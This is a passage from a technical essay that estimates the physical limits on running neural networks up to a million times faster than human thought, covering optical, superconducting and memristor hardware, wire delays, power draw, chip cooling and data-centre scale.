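Progress towards a network has been slow. When the device was announced, its inventors still had to study how it behaves in arrays. A later MIT thesis by Shen, *Device Stack Optimization for Protonic Non-Volatile Programmable Resistors*, was still about improving the layers of the device itself. *Intercalation of Functional Materials with Phase Transitions for Neuromorphic Applications* (2024) describes an array of proton-based devices that another group built and used to change the colours of a 4-by-6-pixel image. *Electrochemical RAM for Energy-Efficient Analog AI Accelerators*, a conference talk on related devices, lists two effects that interfere with training in arrays: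 stored weights drift, and upward and downward adjustments don't match.

### Computing with light

An optical chip can multiply a list of inputs by a matrix in the time light takes to cross it. The chip contains a mesh of interferometers, each of which splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines them. The delay determines how much light leaves through each of two exits, so it works as an adjustable weight.

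In 2024, Saumil Bandyopadhyay, Dirk Englund and colleagues at MIT demonstrated a complete optical neural network on one chip. It has three layers of six neurons each and 132 adjustable parameters. It sorted speech recordings into six vowels with 92.5 percent accuracy, and light took 410 picoseconds to pass through all three layers.

Ordinary electronics might do this about as quickly. A layer with six inputs needs one multiplication and three rounds of addition, which take about 60 gate delays by the earlier count. In a 12-nanometre process, three such layers take 0.6 nanoseconds, not counting wire delays. Light's advantage should grow with distance, since a light signal doesn't have to charge a long wire.

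*The role of all-optical neural networks* (Matuszewski, Prystupiuk and Opala, 2023) estimates that a centimetre-wide optical network would have a latency on the order of picoseconds. Light takes 33 picoseconds to cross a centimetre even in a vacuum, so tens to hundreds of picoseconds is more realistic. At 100 picoseconds, a pass through the network would be almost 600,000 times faster than the HC1's 59 microseconds per token.

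Size is one reason no such machine exists. Light is hard to confine to spaces much smaller than its wavelength, about a micrometre, whereas transistors are far smaller than that. Matuszewski and colleagues assume that each weight takes up 10 square micrometres, which they consider conservative. At that size, 8 billion weights would cover 800 square centimetres, about 100 times the area of the HC1. They suggest stacking optical chips, which would work if the chips gave off little heat.

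A network also needs a nonlinear function after each layer, because without it any number of layers could do no more than a single matrix multiplication. Beams of light barely affect each other, so this step is hard to do with light alone. The MIT chip diverts a little of the light to a detector, whose current controls how much of the remaining light passes. Some materials make light interact much more strongly, but no one has built a large network from them.

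Many optical processors avoid the problem by converting the light to electrical signals after every layer. Matuszewski and colleagues estimate that this takes a picojoule or more per value, which is only about a femtojoule per operation when shared among 1,000 inputs. A network that stayed optical throughout might need 10,000 times less energy, but it would have to keep the signal strong and accurate through every layer. In their simulations, tolerance of faulty components increased with a network's width and decreased with its number of layers.

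In larger optical processors, converting signals between electronics and light adds latency. In 2025, the company Lightelligence reported a processor with more than 16,000 optical components that multiplies by a 64 by 64 matrix of weights in as little as 3 nanoseconds. An electronic circuit for the same multiplication would take an estimated 90 gate delays, or about 0.3 nanoseconds. Light crosses the optical chip quickly, but electronics have to prepare the inputs and read the results.

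Lightmatter, another company, reported the same year that its optical processor could run standard image and language networks almost as accurately as digital chips. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, which works out to 2.4 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, compared with 1.4 for an H100. The processor reuses its optical circuits for different parts of a network, so it has to load new weights for each part, much as a GPU does.

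### Superconducting circuits

Superconducting circuits have the fastest switches. Their basic component is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. When the current through a junction exceeds a critical value, the junction emits a brief voltage pulse and resets. The pulse's voltage multiplied by its duration is always 2.07 millivolt-picoseconds, a value fixed by quantum mechanics, so a pulse of about one millivolt lasts about two picoseconds. In 1999, researchers at Stony Brook University reached 770 GHz with a simple superconducting circuit that emits one pulse for every two it receives.

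A junction fires at a threshold and then resets, so it is also well suited to serve as an artificial neuron. In 2017, Kenneth Segall and colleagues connected two such neurons and studied when they fired in step. The neurons operated on a picosecond timescale and used about 10⁻¹⁷ joules per spike. The circuit settled into its pattern more than 70,000 times faster than a conventional computer could simulate it. Although the circuit had only two neurons, they are 100 million times faster than the brain's if we compare one spike every 10 picoseconds with one every millisecond.

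Researchers have since designed larger networks, mostly in simulation. Michael Schneider and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology simulated a small superconducting network that learns simple functions by adjusting its own weights. Each adjustment takes about a nanosecond.

These circuits need temperatures of about 4 kelvin. One switching event releases around 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, but a large refrigerator uses several hundred joules to remove each joule of heat at that temperature. This brings the total close to 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about the same as for a modern transistor. Cooling therefore cancels most of the energy advantage but does not affect the speed advantage.

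Low density is a more serious obstacle. In 2017, Vasili Semenov and colleagues described a test circuit with 809,000 junctions, at a density of 1.3 million per square centimetre. NVIDIA's B200 fits roughly 10,000 times as many transistors into the same area. Junctions are hard to pack closely because each one needs a loop of wire large enough to hold a magnetic field, and neighbouring loops disturb each other.

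Superconducting pulses are also difficult to copy. A transistor gate can drive several others directly, but a standard superconducting gate can drive only one, so every extra destination needs a small splitting circuit. Sending one input to 10,000 multipliers would take 9,999 splitters arranged in 14 levels. Superconducting memory is bulky too, so a large network would have to store its weights elsewhere or spread them over a very large area.

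### Latency and network size

The fastest devices run the smallest networks, except for the HC1, a hardwired chip made of ordinary transistors. It has 18,000 times as many weights as the memristor network, but one pass through its network takes only about a third longer.

| Hardware | Size of the network | Time per result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting neurons | 2 neurons | Picoseconds per spike | Measured |
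| MIT's optical chip | 132 parameters | 0.41 nanoseconds | Measured |
| AXOL1TL on an FPGA, first version | A few thousand weights at most (rough estimate) | 50 nanoseconds | Time limit in operation |
| BrainScaleS | 208 neurons, 8,880 connections | 50 microseconds, or 2.4 milliseconds with set-up | Measured |
| Memristor network | 443,000 weights, of which 1,320 on the chip | 44 microseconds | Partly simulated |
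| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion weights | 59 microseconds | Maker's figure |

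## A budget for a machine a million times faster

Two worked examples combine the limits. Example A is a language model that writes text a million times faster than people read. Example B is a network that does as much arithmetic as a brain, but a million times faster. The calculations show which limits would cause problems for each machine, though neither is a finished design.

### Example A: a token every 200 nanoseconds

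People read about five tokens a second, or one every 200 milliseconds, so a machine a million times faster has 200 nanoseconds per token. Suppose the model uses 100 billion weights for each token and has 100 layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer. These 200 multiplications have to run in order, so each can take one nanosecond.

Each step uses 500 million weights, which form a grid of about 22,400 by 22,400. Adding 22,400 products in pairs takes 15 rounds. The multiplication takes 30 gate delays and each round of addition takes 10, so the whole chain takes 180 gate delays, or 0.58 nanoseconds in a 12-nanometre process. That leaves 0.42 nanoseconds for moving data and storing results.

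| Signal | Distance in 1 nanosecond | Distance in 0.42 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum | 30 cm | 12.6 cm |
| Good copper wire | 15 cm | 6.3 cm |
| Thinnest chip wire, with repeaters | 3 mm | 1.3 mm |

At 246 femtojoules each, the 100 billion multiply-accumulates for one token use about 25 millijoules. The machine generates 5 million tokens a second, so its arithmetic draws 123 kilowatts.

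A real machine would draw more, because this figure leaves out memory, wiring between circuits and the comparisons that attention makes with earlier text. On Exstill's simulated chip, each token took 3.4 times as much energy in total as its arithmetic alone. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cut this ratio to 1.8 by redesigning the model along with the chip. At those ratios, Example A would draw 220 to 420 kilowatts. That is a small load for a data centre, but the machine has to release all that heat in a very small space.

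The hardwired design for GPT-oss 120B fits 120 billion weights onto 13,232 square millimetres of silicon. On about that much silicon, Example A's arithmetic would give off about 9.3 watts per square millimetre (123,000 W ÷ 13,232 mm²).

For comparison, NVIDIA's current AI chip, Rubin, has an unofficial power rating of 2.3 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. Rubin has two pieces of silicon, each about as large as manufacturers can print. The *2024 Annual Report* of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, puts that limit at about 830 square millimetres. Rubin therefore gives off at most 2,300 ÷ 1,660 = 1.4 watts per square millimetre, and probably less, since some of the power goes to the memory stacks beside the processor. Example A would give off at least 6.6 times as much heat per square millimetre.

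### Why the area is the weakest assumption

The hardwired design saves space by taking in each number one bit at a time, but a machine this fast couldn't do the same. An 8-bit number needs eight clock ticks. At the 1 GHz clock speed Liu and colleagues designed the circuits for, that takes eight nanoseconds, but Example A has only one nanosecond for the entire step.

Circuits that take in all the bits at once need far more room. Liu and colleagues estimate that giving every weight its own fixed multiplier would take 176,000 square millimetres, about four wafers' worth of silicon. The larger area makes cooling much easier but lengthens the wires:

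| | Compact circuits | One fixed multiplier per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Total silicon | 13,232 mm² | 176,000 mm² |
| Heat from arithmetic | 9.3 W/mm² | 0.7 W/mm² |
| Silicon for one step | 66 mm² | 880 mm² |
| Copper delay along two edges of that area | 0.11 ns | 0.40 ns |
| Time available | 0.42 ns | 0.42 ns |

The larger version gives off about half as much heat per square millimetre as Rubin. But signals take 0.40 of the 0.42 nanoseconds to cross its longest wires, which leaves almost no time to store results. These wires would also have to be thick copper, and only a limited number fit on a chip.

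Each step would now fill more than one full-sized chip, so the machine would have to pass results between chips about once a nanosecond. A message between chips in Liu and colleagues' design can take nearly 100 nanoseconds, so two messages could use up all the time available for a token. Example A would have to run on uncut wafers like those Cerebras makes, with far more direct connections between them than ordinary chips have.

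The machine therefore depends on finding circuits between these two extremes, small enough to keep wire delays short and large enough to cool. A newer process with shorter gate delays would help, but counting attention in full would double or triple the number of steps, leaving too little time in each step even for the arithmetic.

### Getting the heat out

A chip's heat leaves through its surface, so the more heat each square millimetre gives off, the hotter the chip must be compared with its coolant. Today's most powerful AI chips usually sit under a cold plate, a metal block with liquid running through it. A soft material fills the gap between the chip and the plate, and heat passes through it slowly.

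Engineers can avoid this layer by running water over the silicon itself. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which TSMC covered the backs of dummy chips with tiny silicon pillars and pumped water between them. At 8 litres a minute, the water removed 5.3 kilowatts from heaters covering about 1,400 square millimetres, or nearly 4 watts per square millimetre. Cold plates removed 1.9 to 3 kilowatts at 1 to 2 litres a minute, and raising the flow above 4 litres a minute helped little.

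The year before, TSMC had reported a higher figure for a similar package, more than 7 watts per square millimetre on the backs of its logic chips (Nenni 2025, *Breaking the Thermal Wall*). But the package's total was about 2.6 kilowatts, which an area of only 370 square millimetres would produce at that density, so the figure may describe the hottest areas and not the whole package.

Microsoft has tried the method on a working NVIDIA processor with channels etched into the silicon. Ahmad and colleagues report that this cut the processor's resistance to heat flow by 51 to 60 percent. The channels can clog, but Microsoft recorded only nine possible clogs in about 4,370 observations over six months.

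The best laboratory coolers provide more cooling than Example A's compact version needs for its arithmetic. A team at Peking University built a cooler into the back of a piece of silicon, using three layers of channels and jets. Babar's *Next-Gen Cooling* (2025) reports that it removed up to 30 watts per square millimetre. At 10 watts per square millimetre, the temperature rose by at most 65 degrees Celsius, according to Electronics For You's *Three Layer Microfluidic Device Cools Small Electronics*.

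At 9.3 watts per square millimetre, Example A's chips would be about 60 degrees hotter than their cooling water. Rubin's cooling system uses water at 45 degrees, which would put the chips at 105 degrees, about the most that ordinary processors tolerate. Water at 20 degrees would keep them at 80, but might require a chiller, which warmer water often makes unnecessary. If the whole machine used 3.4 times as much energy as its arithmetic, it would give off 32 watts per square millimetre, slightly more than the Peking device's record.

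Supplying the power is hard too. At one volt, 123 kilowatts requires a current of 123,000 amperes, which has to reach an area the size of a small plate. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Eyes Chip-Level Microchannel Cooling* (2026), a TSMC research director expects the power of AI systems to rise about sixfold in five years and names power delivery and cooling as two key challenges.

Packing parts closer together makes cooling harder. If engineers halve a machine's length, width and height, its signals have half as far to go, but the same heat has to escape through a quarter of the surface area. Stacking chips also makes cooling harder. Ten stacked chips give off ten times as much heat as one chip from the same footprint, and heat from the middle chips has to pass through the outer ones.

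Water can also flow through the stack. In *Two-phase Liquid Cooling*, Feng, Tang and colleagues ran water through two stacked chips, which handled 126 and 140 watts. But each of the 16 chips in the compact version of Example A would give off 7,700 watts. The water channels also push the layers apart, which lengthens the wires between them.

### Example B: the brain's arithmetic, a million times faster

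On the usual estimate of the brain's arithmetic, a machine a million times faster needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 5 × 10²⁰ multiply-accumulates a second. Multiplying this by the energy of one multiply-accumulate gives the power:

| Efficiency | Joules per multiply-accumulate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing two 8-bit inputs at the Landauer limit | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 23 watts |
| Limit for conventional chips (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 850 kilowatts |
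| The brain's own, at 10–20 watts | 2–4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10–20 megawatts |
| Present silicon, arithmetic alone | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 123 megawatts |
| H100s at their rated speed | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 700 megawatts |

The weakest assumption is the figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith's main range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, which would put the power needed for arithmetic with present technology between 1.2 megawatts and 12 gigawatts.

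Newer chips need less power if the network can work with 4-bit numbers. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt site full of Rubin chips at 2 × 10²¹ operations a second at 4-bit precision, so Example B would need 50 megawatts if the chips ran at peak speed.

Data centres with enough power already exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Colossus 2, the largest in September, has about 946 megawatts. These figures cover only the computing hardware, and Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

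The H100 version might still be too big for them, because the 700 megawatts covers only the chips. Liu and colleagues allow 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 with its share of the server, or 1,300 megawatts for a million. Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the largest under construction, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

A single site may already do enough total arithmetic for a machine a million times faster than human thought. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would match 1.4 million H100s. On Erdil's preferred measure, a site that size does more thinking than a million human brains. But it could not use all that arithmetic to run one mind.

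### Why a data centre can't be one fast mind

A single mind uses each weight only once per read from memory, so memory limits its speed long before arithmetic does. At half a byte per weight, Example B would have to read 2.5 × 10²⁰ bytes a second. NVIDIA rates the memory of its 100-megawatt site at 8 × 10¹⁷ bytes a second, so a similar site with the 50 megawatts that Example B needs for arithmetic would read only 4 × 10¹⁷. That is 625 times too slow and would limit one mind to about 1,600 times human speed.

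Distance would still be a problem even with faster memory. To match the brain's long-distance signals at a million times the speed, a machine has to send signals across its full length in 17 to 33 nanoseconds. A signal in glass fibre takes 1.5 microseconds to travel the length of a 300-metre building, which is 45 to 90 times too long. For a mind a million times faster than a person's, that delay would be like waiting a second and a half for a signal to cross the brain.

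Many data centres are larger still. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one site. A signal would take 50 microseconds to travel that far in fibre, however much power the machine used. In that time, a mind running a million times faster than a human's would do 50 seconds' worth of human thinking.

A special-purpose machine could be much smaller. On a low estimate, the brain has 100 trillion synapses. At the density of the hardwired design, one weight for each synapse would fit on 11 square metres of silicon. With present arithmetic circuits, that silicon would give off about 11 watts per square millimetre. Spreading the circuits over 88 square metres would bring the heat per square millimetre down to Rubin's level. If each layer of chips were two centimetres thick with its cooling and wiring, the machine would fit into a cube 1.2 metres wide, well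 within the limit of 2.5 to 5 metres for copper wiring.

But the cube also needs room for the water. At the flow TSMC used, 8 litres a minute for every 5.3 kilowatts, the machine would need about 3 cubic metres of water a second. If a tenth of the cube's cross-section were open to the water, the water would have to move at more than 20 metres a second. Widening the cube to 2.5 metres would lower this to 5 metres a second, which is still very fast for narrow channels, and would make the cube as wide as the shorter of the two distance limits allows. If the 2.5-metre machine were as energy-efficient as the brain, it would give off only 10 to 20 megawatts, and the water could move at less than a metre a second.

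*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* quotes the programmer John Carmack describing something close to Example B, a tightly packed "zetta scale" (10²¹) machine that gives off a gigawatt in a swimming pool of coolant. A million-fold speed-up would require a small pool, because light takes 83 nanoseconds to cross 25 metres, which is at least two and a half times too long.

### A thousand times faster instead of a million

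Dividing the speed-up by a thousand relaxes every limit by the same factor:

| | A million times faster | A thousand times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Example A: time per token | 200 nanoseconds | 200 microseconds |
| Example A: time per step | 1 nanosecond | 1 microsecond |
| Example A: light travel per step | 30 centimetres | 300 metres |
| Example A: power for arithmetic | 123 kilowatts | 123 watts |
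| Example A: heat, compact circuits | 9.3 W/mm² | 0.009 W/mm² |
| Example B: power for present arithmetic | 123 megawatts | 123 kilowatts |
| Example B: power on H100s at rated speed | 700 megawatts | 700 kilowatts |
| Example B: largest width with copper | 2.5–5 metres | 2.5–5 kilometres |

At a thousand times human speed, Example A hardly needs new technology. It has to generate 5,000 tokens a second, and the Groq 3 LPX already generates 3,431 with a model about a third as large. The machine no longer needs a multiplier for every weight, because each multiplier can process hundreds of weights in the time available. Slower steps also allow a lower voltage, which reduces the energy per operation.

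At 56,000 femtojoules per weight, reading all 100 billion weights from external memory takes 5.6 joules per token, or 28 kilowatts at this speed. That is over 200 times the power of the arithmetic, so keeping the weights on the chip would save a lot of power even in this slower machine.

Example B is harder, although it would now fit into a data centre. Reading its weights fast enough would require about 11,000 Rubin chips, which would draw about 31 megawatts. If the network has 100 layers and takes 500 microseconds to make a judgement that takes a human half a second, each layer has 5 microseconds. With the fast links that Davies and colleagues assume, the exchanges between chips would take 4.5 microseconds per layer, just within that limit. Erdil's formula gives about 850 microseconds per layer, which is 170 times too slow. This is consistent with Cannell's view that a thousand-fold speed-up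 of a brain-sized network is more likely on neuromorphic hardware than on GPUs.

As the target falls from the higher speed to the lower, heat is the first limit to ease. At about 150,000 times human speed, the compact version of Example A would give off no more heat per square millimetre than Rubin. If its 16 chips were connected in a chain, the 15 crossings between them, at 100 nanoseconds each, would limit it to a little over 100,000 times human speed. A brain-like machine with signals travelling through fibre could fill a building 100 metres wide at 34,000 to 66,000 times human speed. The delays between GPUs ease last. With three exchanges per layer at 1.5 microseconds each, Example A could run at most about 440 times faster than people read, however many GPUs shared the work.
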